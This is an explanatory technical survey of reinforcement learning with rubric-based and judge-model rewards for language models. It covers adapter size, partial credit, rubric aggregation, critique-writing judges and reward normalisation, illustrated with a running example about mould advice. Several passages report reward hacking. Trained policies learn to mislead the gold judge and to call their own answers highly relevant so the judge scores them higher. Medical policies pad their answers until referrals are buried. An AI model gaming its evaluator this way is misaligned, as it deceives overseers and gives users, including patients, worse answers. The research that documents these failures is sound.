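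Rank-1 adapters performed about as well as full training with both kinds of reward. With one reward per answer, accuracy on unseen MATH problems was 55.0% at rank 1 and 55.3% with full training. With one reward per token, it was 42.7% and 42.0%. This is evidence against using adapter size to measure how much information a model learns, but it isn't decisive. Each run had only 100 steps of 16 samples, so even the per-token reward may not have provided enough information to fill the smallest adapter, and a test on 100 problems can't detect a difference of a few points.

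Rank 1 was not enough in other experiments. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 40.5% before reinforcement learning, 44.9% after training all its parameters and 43.9% after training a rank-16 adapter. With a rank-1 adapter, it stayed at 40.5%. They conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of adjustable parameters.

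A difference in learning rates may explain part of the disagreement. Yin and colleagues used the same settings for every method in their main comparison, but Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for adapters is about ten times the best rate for full training. An adapter that learns too slowly is easy to mistake for one that is too small. Larger adapters are also not always safer. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), performance with GRPO was stable across low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high ones, and neither larger batches nor larger groups prevented the collapse. The way an adapter shapes the update evidently matters as well as its number of parameters.

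### Thirteen parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer parameters than rank-1 LoRA uses. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds every change to the model from fixed random matrices and the main directions of the model's weight matrices. Training adjusts only a few numbers that set how much of each random matrix to use, and many parts of the network can share the same numbers.

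Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 76% of the GSM8K test problems before training. Training went through the dataset's 7,500 word problems three times, with four samples per problem. With 13 adjustable numbers, which take up 26 bytes, the model solved 91% of the test problems after GRPO and 83% after supervised training. With 120 numbers, the figures were 95% and 84%. In the 13-number GRPO run, the checker returned 90,000 verdicts, and all the changes that training made to the model fit in 208 bits.

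Such a small update can work only because the other 7.6 billion parameters already contain nearly everything needed to solve the problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. Another of their experiments supports this reading. When they trained on harder problems with a different setup, the score they quote for the same untrained model on GSM8K was 88.2%, and training 13 parameters raised it to 91.8%. Much of the gain from 76% to 91% may therefore reflect how the model presented its answers or how the researchers prompted it. But accuracy also rose from 30.0% to 54.5% on AMC23, a set of competition problems, so presentation can't explain all the gains unless it also matters a great deal on harder tests.

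Qwen's pretraining also complicates the 13-parameter result. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters to match Qwen's performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. If so, some of its apparent learning to reason is learning to bring out solutions it had already seen. Thinking Machines chose Llama for its main experiments because Qwen's developers say they included data to improve its mathematics. Prior exposure is therefore a much weaker objection to the rank-1 result than to the 13-parameter one.

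All the experiments with tiny adapters used mathematics, and Morris and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to science or creative writing. The experiments also don't show that the model needed only 208 bits of feedback, because an adapter's size limits only how much the model can keep. The number of samples needed depends on how long it takes to find out what is worth keeping.

### Is reinforcement learning inefficient?

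One number per sample looks extremely wasteful compared with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Ord estimates that each token in pretraining provides up to 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 bits for most of the process. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives a single pass or fail, which comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent on a long task may write a million tokens. Since processing a token takes roughly as much computation in both, he concludes that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information per unit of computation.

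This estimate assumes a pass rate of 50%, which is the best case. At 1%, the information per sample falls by another factor of twelve. A model that succeeded once in 100,000 attempts would get about 0.0002 bits from each attempt, so reinforcement learning could hardly begin until other training had raised the pass rate. This would explain why developers apply reinforcement learning to models that are already capable.

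Training with pass-or-fail rewards has still produced large gains in mathematics and programming, often from far fewer samples than pretraining would suggest. Ord guesses that the shortage of information leads to a lack of breadth. A model can become very good at the tasks it practises, but it no longer picks up the thousands of unrelated skills that come with predicting text on every subject. He also grants that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that bits differ in value. Some of the bits in pretraining text, for example, only specify the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

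Thinking Machines puts typical training text at about one bit per token, so a 300-token answer about mould contains about 300 bits, most of them about phrasing. A model that learns by imitation has to learn the phrasing along with the advice to open a window, because nothing in the text shows which part matters. A safety mark gives the model at most one bit of information, but all of it is about safety.

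Morris and colleagues use this argument to explain why reinforcement learning did so much better than supervised training with 13 trainable parameters. Because the incidental wording cancels out over many samples, a few bits can improve the model a lot if they all concern the task. But their comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the supervised runs imitated solutions the model hadn't written. The researchers acknowledge that training on the model's own answers might give different results.

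The argument also depends on what the model could do before this training. A few bits can select among things a policy already does some of the time, but they can't teach it a language or the facts of chemistry. A better pretrained model needs fewer bits to reach the behaviour the developer wants, which fits the finding by Morris and colleagues that larger models needed fewer adjustable parameters.

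This defence of learning from one number works when the comparison is with pretraining, where most of the extra bits have little to do with the task. It works less well when the comparison is with a critique such as "Don't include n", because nearly every word of the critique concerns the task.

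## How does richer feedback make that number better?

Writing a critique can improve training even if the update uses only the final reward, because it can help the judge assign a more accurate one. Similarly, a teacher who checks an essay against a list of criteria may grade it more fairly than one who reads it once and picks a number, although both give a single grade. A more accurate reward improves the advantages in the policy gradient, while the score vectors and the update rule stay the same.

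### A sum of marks or one overall grade

Gunjal and colleagues tested two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula combines the marks. If $c_j$ is the mark on criterion $j$, either 0 or 1, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. Suppose the mould rubric gives accuracy a weight of 5, safety 3 and completeness 2. W, X, Y and Z then receive rewards of 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.575. X, which gets the cause of mould wrong, now has a slightly negative advantage, whereas equal weights gave it the same reward as W.

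In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including a label for the importance of each criterion, and gives the answer one grade from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose numerical weights. The judge can also treat a dangerous error as decisive, while in a weighted sum good marks on other criteria can make up for it. But developers can't trace the grade back to particular criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on sets of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini judged 16 answers to each question, using a rubric that another model had written from a reference answer. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with a judge that graded from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond,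 a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. They found explicit sums easier to interpret but potentially brittle, because good weights are hard to find. A finer scale can't explain why implicit aggregation did better, since its grade has only ten possible values and a weighted sum of seven or eight marks usually has a few dozen.

A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench and 1,000 others for testing, helps to show where the improvement comes from.

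| What the judge had when giving its grade | Trained model's result on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 percentage points and a rubric alone added 8.1, so much of the benefit seems to come from telling the judge more about what a good answer contains, in whatever form. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics changed the result only slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Tailoring the rubric to each question mattered more than the labels did, and a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse.

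GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both the main training runs and the HealthBench tests, so some of the 31% gain may reflect that judge's preferences. The gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, because each question has a known correct option.

A rubric is not always better than a single grade. Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each kind of feedback and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the trained model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The win rate was 42.2% after training with an overall grade, 39.5% with rubrics written by a model and 46.4% with rubrics written by people. Some of the difference between grades and rubrics may come from the grader, because o3-mini gave the overall grades and GPT-4.1-mini marked the rubrics.

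### Partial credit and judging errors

Bhattarai and colleagues set out mathematically why a reward built from many marks might be better than a single verdict. Let $z_j$ be the share of the available credit that an answer earns on criterion $j$, and let $W$ be the sum of the weights. The reward is

$$r = \sum_j \alpha_j z_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{w_j}{W}.$$

They call this a projection. The list of marks is a point in a space with one dimension per criterion, and the reward measures how far the point lies along the direction that the weights define. Two answers can be far apart in that space and still have the same reward, as W, X and Y did with equal weights.

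The projection still distinguishes answers more finely than a pass or fail. Three yes-or-no marks with weights of 5, 3 and 2 produce seven different rewards, from 0 to 1. There are eight combinations of marks, but meeting only the first criterion earns the same reward as meeting only the other two. The finer scale matters most early in training, when almost no answer is fully correct. Suppose a policy meets each of the three criteria 20% of the time, independently of the others, so that only 0.8% of its answers meet all three. If the judge passes only those answers, 94% of groups of eight answers receive identical rewards within the group, and the policy learns nothing from them. With partial credit, this happens in only about 0.5% of groups.

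In Bhattarai and colleagues' method, a model writes each question and its rubric from a passage in a scientific document. The judge sees the passage, but the policy has to answer without it. The judge can therefore penalise a claim that sounds plausible but contradicts the passage.

Adding up marks can also average out some of the judge's mistakes. If every mark contains an independent random error with variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the error in the reward is

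$$\tau^2 \sum_j \alpha_j^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

$M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria. For weights of 5, 3 and 2, the total is 10 and the squares add up to 38, so $M_{\text{eff}}$ is $10^2/38$, or about 2.6. Three equal weights would give 3, while weights of 8, 1 and 1 would give only about 1.5, because one criterion dominates the sum.

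The formula doesn't prove that a rubric is less noisy than an overall grade, because an overall grade may be less noisy than a single mark. A judge may already average over several aspects of an answer when choosing a grade.

It also depends on the errors being independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance becomes

$$\tau^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M_{\text{eff}}}\right),$$

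which stays above $\rho\tau^2$ however many criteria the rubric has. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, independent errors reduce the variance by 62%, but errors with a correlation of 0.5 reduce it by only 31%. Shared errors are quite likely here, because the judge gives all the marks for an answer in one response. A judge that is impressed by a confident tone may be too generous on accuracy, completeness and safety at the same time.

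More samples don't necessarily help either. Random variation in how leniently the judge scores answers averages out over many samples, so it only slows learning. But if the judge consistently gives higher scores to answers with a confident tone, more samples train the policy to sound confident.

To test the method, Bhattarai and colleagues produced about 100,000 questions from documents held by the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using 64 questions per step and 32 answers per question. On held-out questions, the model earned 71.7% of the available reward, compared with 26.1% before training and 41.8% after supervised training on example answers. Its accuracy also rose on four benchmarks unrelated to the documents.

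| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

GPQA questions have four options, and the original model did no better than random guessing, so part of the science gain may come from learning to settle on an answer in the expected format. The results come from a single training run and have no confidence intervals. The 71.7% was also measured with the same judge that supplied the rewards.

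Most importantly, the experiments didn't include a policy trained on a single overall grade from the same judge with the same hidden passage, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from splitting the reward into criteria and how much from giving the judge the passage. They also didn't compare partial credit with pass-or-fail grading.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) gave partial credit for answers to questions about heart problems. A judge assessed each criterion separately, and a formula turned the results into a continuous reward. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 500 heart-related HealthBench prompts rose from 36.2% to 50.2%, close to the 50.8% of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The model had also gone through supervised training before GRPO, so not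 all of the 14-point gain can be attributed to the reward.

### Reward models that write a critique first

A judge can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), which trains models to handle images as well as text, the reward model first writes a critique $c$, and a small extra layer then computes a reward $r(x,y,c)$ from the prompt $x$, the answer $y$ and the critique. Other reward models end their critique with a grade or the name of the better answer. In all these designs, the critique affects the policy only by changing the verdict.

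Developers usually train such models by rewarding correct verdicts. But a model that chooses between two answers is right half the time by chance, so training can reinforce a critique that is full of mistakes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, therefore reward the critique as well. A second model, which has learned from critiques written by people, lists the points that a good critique should cover. It then counts how many points the critique gets right ($m$), leaves out ($u$) or gets wrong ($e$). A wrong verdict earns nothing, and a correct one earns

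$$1 + \lambda\,\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the critique counts. A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong gets 0.67 for the fraction. The method improved the reward models' accuracy on all seven benchmarks that the researchers used.

Human critiques are expensive, however, and comparing a model's critique with them is unreliable. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used the similarity between the two to measure quality and found this measure 85.71% accurate. The errors made training unstable, and adding a term based on the verdict fixed this.

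Critiques and reasoning tend to make judges more accurate, but their effect on the trained policy is much less clear. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that graded answers directly, from 0 to 9, with judges that reasoned first. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold" judge, whose grades counted as the truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those grades, then used them as judges in GRPO training. The table gives each small judge's agreement with the gold judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

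| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's grades for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on grades only | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
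| 8B, reasoning, trained on grades only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |

Agreement with the gold judge is a poor guide to the last column. The 4B judge that had learned the gold judge's reasoning agreed with it less often than either 14B judge did, but trained policies that the gold judge rated far higher. Rubrics made the 14B judge more accurate but did not prevent reward hacking, in which a policy's rewards from its own judge keep rising while its quality falls.

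The reasoning judges produced a better reward by the experiment's own standard, the gold judge's score, but that score had stopped measuring quality. Liu and colleagues read the answers of the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge and found that the policy had learned to mislead the gold judge instead of answering well. The same policy also did very well on a public benchmark with a different judge.

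*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for creative writing. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit. Smaller judges were trained on its choices, and those that reasoned before choosing were more accurate at every size. But policies trained with judges that answered directly reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight comparisons. The average difference was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three.

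The researchers also saved one reasoning judge at several points in its own training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the later version with 82.3%.

These policies learned through online direct preference optimisation rather than a policy gradient. This method raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other. The judges also differed in their training method, so reasoning itself may not have caused the difference. A second, larger judge compared a sample of stories and preferred those from the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, barely more than half. 94% of the stories from one highly rated policy began with the same line.

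The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold judge reasoned at length and the judges that had learned its reasoning did best, while in Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the gold judge answered directly and so did the best judges. In both cases, resembling the gold judge may have mattered more than writing a critique. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results but didn't test it.

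*SHE* (2025) reports a small gain from written critiques in an industrial system that rates the relevance of shopping search results. A reward model that output only a number raised a combined measure of accuracy from 77.04 to 77.31, and one that wrote a critique raised it to 77.66. The 0.35-point difference between the two is about the size of the sampling error on 13,000 test cases.

### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy

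Developers often choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which it scores the better answer higher. This measure can become unreliable during training, because the policy's answers change and may soon look nothing like the test cases. Even a test on the policy's current answers would count all mistakes equally, although some are worse than others.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy in which every answer to a prompt has its own adjustable value, called a logit. Raising an answer's logit makes it more likely. Under an exact policy gradient, the logit of answer $y$ changes at the rate

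$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. The answer's probability multiplies its advantage, so a common answer with a modest advantage can grow much faster than a rare one with a large advantage.

Suppose a policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 30% of the time, and each of 69 bad answers 1% of the time. The next table compares accurate rewards with those from a faulty judge that gives the mediocre answer the same reward as the bad ones.

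| Answer | Probability | Accurate reward | Rate of change | Faulty reward | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.014 | 1 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 30% | 0.8 | +0.372 | −1 | −0.006 |
| Each bad answer | 1% | −1 | −0.006 | −1 | −0.0002 |

With accurate rewards, the mediocre answer's logit rises about 26 times as fast as the best answer's. Since probabilities must add up to one, the best answer at first becomes less likely. With the faulty rewards, the best answer becomes more likely from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough.

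They call an error like this one beneficial. Other errors make almost no difference, such as those on answers the policy rarely writes, or those that leave a poor answer's reward below average. Errors are harmful when they give a common, bad answer an above-average reward. If that reward is the highest of all, the policy learns the wrong behaviour, and more samples won't help. A moderately high reward can still delay learning for a long time.

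The proof assumes that raising the probability of one answer doesn't directly raise the probability of similar ones. In a real network, answers share weights, so learning a mediocre answer that resembles the best one may help the policy reach the best one. Shang and colleagues therefore also trained four language models with 13 different reward models, treating another reward model's scores as the true reward. Ranking accuracy poorly predicted how much the policies improved. A modified measure, which ignores errors that leave the worse answers below the policy's average reward, usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4.

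The analysis also shows a risk of partial credit. Partly correct answers are mediocre answers that earn a moderate reward, and early in training they may be far more common than fully correct ones. Shang and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two formal requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while under the stricter reward it learned both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well.

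There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed. This is expected when fully correct answers are so rare that nearly every group provides no learning signal under the stricter reward. Partial credit helps a policy start learning, but the policy can then stop improving before its answers are fully correct.

### Revising the rubric during training

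A policy may develop faults during training that the rubric's author didn't foresee. Rezaei and colleagues mention policies that learned to call their own answers highly relevant, which often persuaded the judge.

The OnlineRubrics method updates the rubric during training. For each prompt, it takes eight answers from the current policy and pairs them with eight from an earlier version. A second language model looks for differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't yet cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the original rubric, and the judge marks the policy's answers against the longer list.

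The language model may only add criteria about something in one of the two answers. In the mould example, it couldn't add a criterion about an extractor fan if neither answer mentioned one. This restriction does little harm, because a criterion that every answer in the group fails doesn't change their advantages.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do. Let $g_U$ be the average gradient under the complete rubric, $g_R$ the gradient under the incomplete one, $s$ a sample's score vector and $w_I$ the list of missing weights. Then

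$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s\rVert^2}\;\sum_j |w_{I,j}|.$$

The two rewards can differ by at most the total missing weight, and the first factor is the typical length of a score vector. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit. The proof doesn't cover criteria that are mistaken or have the wrong weight, which a language model could easily propose. The limit applies to the average gradient, so giving the policy more samples doesn't remove this kind of error.

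Revising the rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% with fixed human rubrics to 55.0%. Adding criteria based on single answers instead of pairs gave 48.1%, and adding the same general requirements to every prompt gave 44.4%, so comparing answers seems important to the method. In a separate run on expert questions, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

The AlpacaEval gain shrinks considerably after correcting for the judge's bias toward longer answers. The corrected win rate was 28.2% for the original model, 28.0% for the model trained with fixed human rubrics, and 30.4% for the one trained with revised rubrics. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from longer answers.

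## What disappears when several scores are combined?

Even a good rubric needs a rule to turn its scores into one reward. The usual rule is a weighted sum, in which a higher score on one criterion offsets a lower score on another at a fixed rate. Group normalisation can then change those rates, depending on which other answers are in the group.

### When easy criteria make up for a critical one

Under a weighted sum, an answer that misses the most important criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures how this affects medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the standard weighted sum of a judge's marks, then scored it on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on doctor-written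 criteria held out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| How the marks became a reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
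| One overall grade for the same list of criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| All criteria in a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in the text. Two judge models given no rubric also chose the untrained model's medical answers over the trained model's, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

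Before any training, the researchers could see the problem in the reward by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and even a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed it by about 1 point. Even with more samples, a weighted sum can give the same reward for deciding whether a patient needs urgent care, which takes clinical reasoning, as for reminding them to drink water, which takes almost none.

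Length alone doesn't explain the damage, since answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. The training data don't explain it either, because supervised training on example answers from the same collection raised appropriateness to 66.3. The effect does depend on the subject. In a comparison of four subjects, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. A language model measured all of these changes, so they are not clinical results.

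### Criteria that must hold together

One repair puts related criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ their total weight and $c_j$ the mark on criterion $j$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{j \in I_k} c_j}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

The product is 1 if all the marks in the group are 1, and otherwise 0. Suppose the mould rubric groups accuracy and safety with a weight of 2 and leaves completeness by itself with a weight of 1. The rewards for W, X, Y and Z are then 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. W now scores higher than Y, because Y's complete instructions no longer make up for the bleach in a closed room. But if all three criteria form one group, every answer gets 0 and the policy learns nothing.

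Grouping also changes how much each improvement raises the expected reward. If the policy meets the criteria independently and is accurate 20% of the time, becoming safer raises the expected reward by only a fifth as much as it would if the policy were always accurate.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a language model sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrote each group as one description. It also added to each a clause that cancels the group's credit for a failure such as delaying urgent care, whatever else the answer contains. This recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost with the weighted sum. The policy was still 17 points below the untrained model, probably because the group scores are added up, so extra material can still raise the total. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

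Strict grouping may not be essential. In medicine, a judge that read the original criteria as one list and gave an overall grade did as well as grouping, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that implicit aggregation beat explicit sums. The benefit seems to come from not giving each criterion a fixed weight. In science, though, an overall grade or groups of unedited criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups.

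### Gates and dependency graphs

A gate lets certain criteria override the others. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides criteria into essential and additional ones. An answer that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets a reward of zero. Any other answer gets the usual weighted sum.

If safety is essential in the mould example, Y's total falls from 2 to 0, while W and X keep 2 and Z keeps 1. Z, which recommends painting over the mould, now ranks above Y. If accuracy is essential too, X, Y and Z all get 0, so X gets the same total for a single wrong claim as Z does for useless advice.

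Before applying the gate, the method stretches each criterion's marks across the group, so that marks of 0.91 and 0.99 become 0.5 and 1. This separates nearly equal answers but also makes the gate much stricter. A criterion with a stretched mark below 1 counts as at most partly met, so an answer that trails the group's best on two essential criteria gets nothing, even if its original marks on both were 0.91.

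A 30-billion-parameter model that handles images and text averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks when trained with this method than when trained on final answers alone, depending on the training data. The method also changed how the judge checks each criterion, so these figures don't show how much the gate contributed.

Some criteria matter only if another one holds. Credit for using evidence, for example, means little if the facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use a language model to draw these dependencies as a graph for each rubric. If $p_i$ is the judge's mark on criterion $i$, between 0 and 1, their method, GEAR, replaces it with

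$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big),$$

where the product runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on. The number $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if criterion $j$ fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if criterion $i$ doesn't apply at all without $j$.

Suppose completeness strongly depends on accuracy. X fails on accuracy, so its completeness mark falls from 1 to 0.2 and its total from 2 to 1.2. If the judge had given accuracy 0.5 instead, completeness would have kept 60% of its credit. A hard gate gives either full credit or none, so one wrong verdict can remove all the credit that depends on it.

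How the scores are combined seems to matter in practice. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 72.6 on medical, writing and legal tasks after training with GEAR, compared with 66.4 with the plain sum and 64.0 with hard gates on the same dependency graph. On the medical test, a graph with randomly rewired dependencies did slightly worse than the plain sum, so the improvement depends on getting the dependencies right.

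Lv and colleagues also tried writing each prerequisite into the text of the dependent criterion and keeping the plain sum. Averaged over two models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. More than half of GEAR's gain therefore came from stating the rubric more clearly. GEAR can also remove too much credit. When the judge rated both a criterion and its prerequisite as probably met, GEAR kept only 27% of the criterion's credit on average, though it kept 65% in a smaller set of cases labelled by people.

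### How normalisation merges different results

Group normalisation can remove differences that survive the sum. *GDPO* starts from two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, so each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives the answers advantages of −1 and +1. If they are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better answer now earns both rewards instead of one. (*GDPO* prints ±0.71 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

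Its remedy is to normalise each reward separately and add the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{ik} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{1k}, \dots, r_{Gk})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{1k}, \dots, r_{Gk})}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is answer $i$'s reward for objective $k$. Totals of 0 and 1 still give −1 and +1, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −2 and +2. A final step normalises the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as developers add rewards. Each group's advantages already average zero, so this step rescales them without changing their signs.

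The next table counts how many different sets of advantages a group can produce with two yes-or-no rewards, ignoring the order of the answers.

| Answers in the group | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 |

GDPO's lead over both alternatives widens as groups get larger, but many ties remain. In one of *GDPO*'s examples, separate normalisation gives all three answers a total advantage of zero. The first two answers earn only one reward, and the third earns only the other. The first reward gives advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and the second gives the opposite, so they cancel. *GDPO* states incorrectly that separate normalisation would tell these answers apart.

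For the four mould answers, separate normalisation gives these values before the batch step:

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | +1 | −1 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| X | −1 | +1 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Y | +1 | +1 | −1.73 | +0.27 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | +0.58 | −1.42 |

The unsafe answer Y drops below W and X, which still tie. But Y's advantage remains positive, so training still pushes the model towards it.

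Y drops because it is the only answer that fails on safety. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation gives it a weight of one over that standard deviation, here 2, 2 and 2.31. A criterion that almost every answer passes or fails has a small standard deviation, so it gets a large weight. If Y had lacked a friendly greeting instead of a safety warning, the greeting would have received the same extra weight. If half the answers in the group had been unsafe, safety would have received no extra weight.

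Separate normalisation helped in *GDPO*'s experiments. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools correctly and in the required format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format in 80.7% of cases, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. The gains were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format. Ye and colleagues also report better image captions when they normalise continuous rewards separately.

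The researchers rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a mathematics competition, its accuracy fell from 29.8% before training to 23.1% after GRPO, but only to 29.4% after GDPO. The share of overlong answers fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and to 6.5% with GDPO.

Changing the weights did little to protect accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers were too long. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this gate raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

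### Which reward dominates

A reward can also dominate simply because its numbers vary more. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, it uses the square root of

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_k r_k\Big) = \sum_k \sum_l \mathrm{Cov}(r_k, r_l).$$

The covariance of two rewards can be large because they rise and fall together or because their scales are large. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), the first two of three rewards are almost perfectly correlated, but the third varies on a much larger scale and by itself supplies 91.1% of the sum.

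CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on scale. It leaves the numerator, the total reward minus the group's average, unchanged. All advantages in a group therefore grow or shrink by the same factor, which changes only how much this prompt counts compared with others in the batch. In the mould example, W, X and Y go from +0.58 to +0.30 and Z goes from −1.73 to −0.90. W, X and Y are still tied, and a reward with a large scale still has the most influence on how the answers rank.

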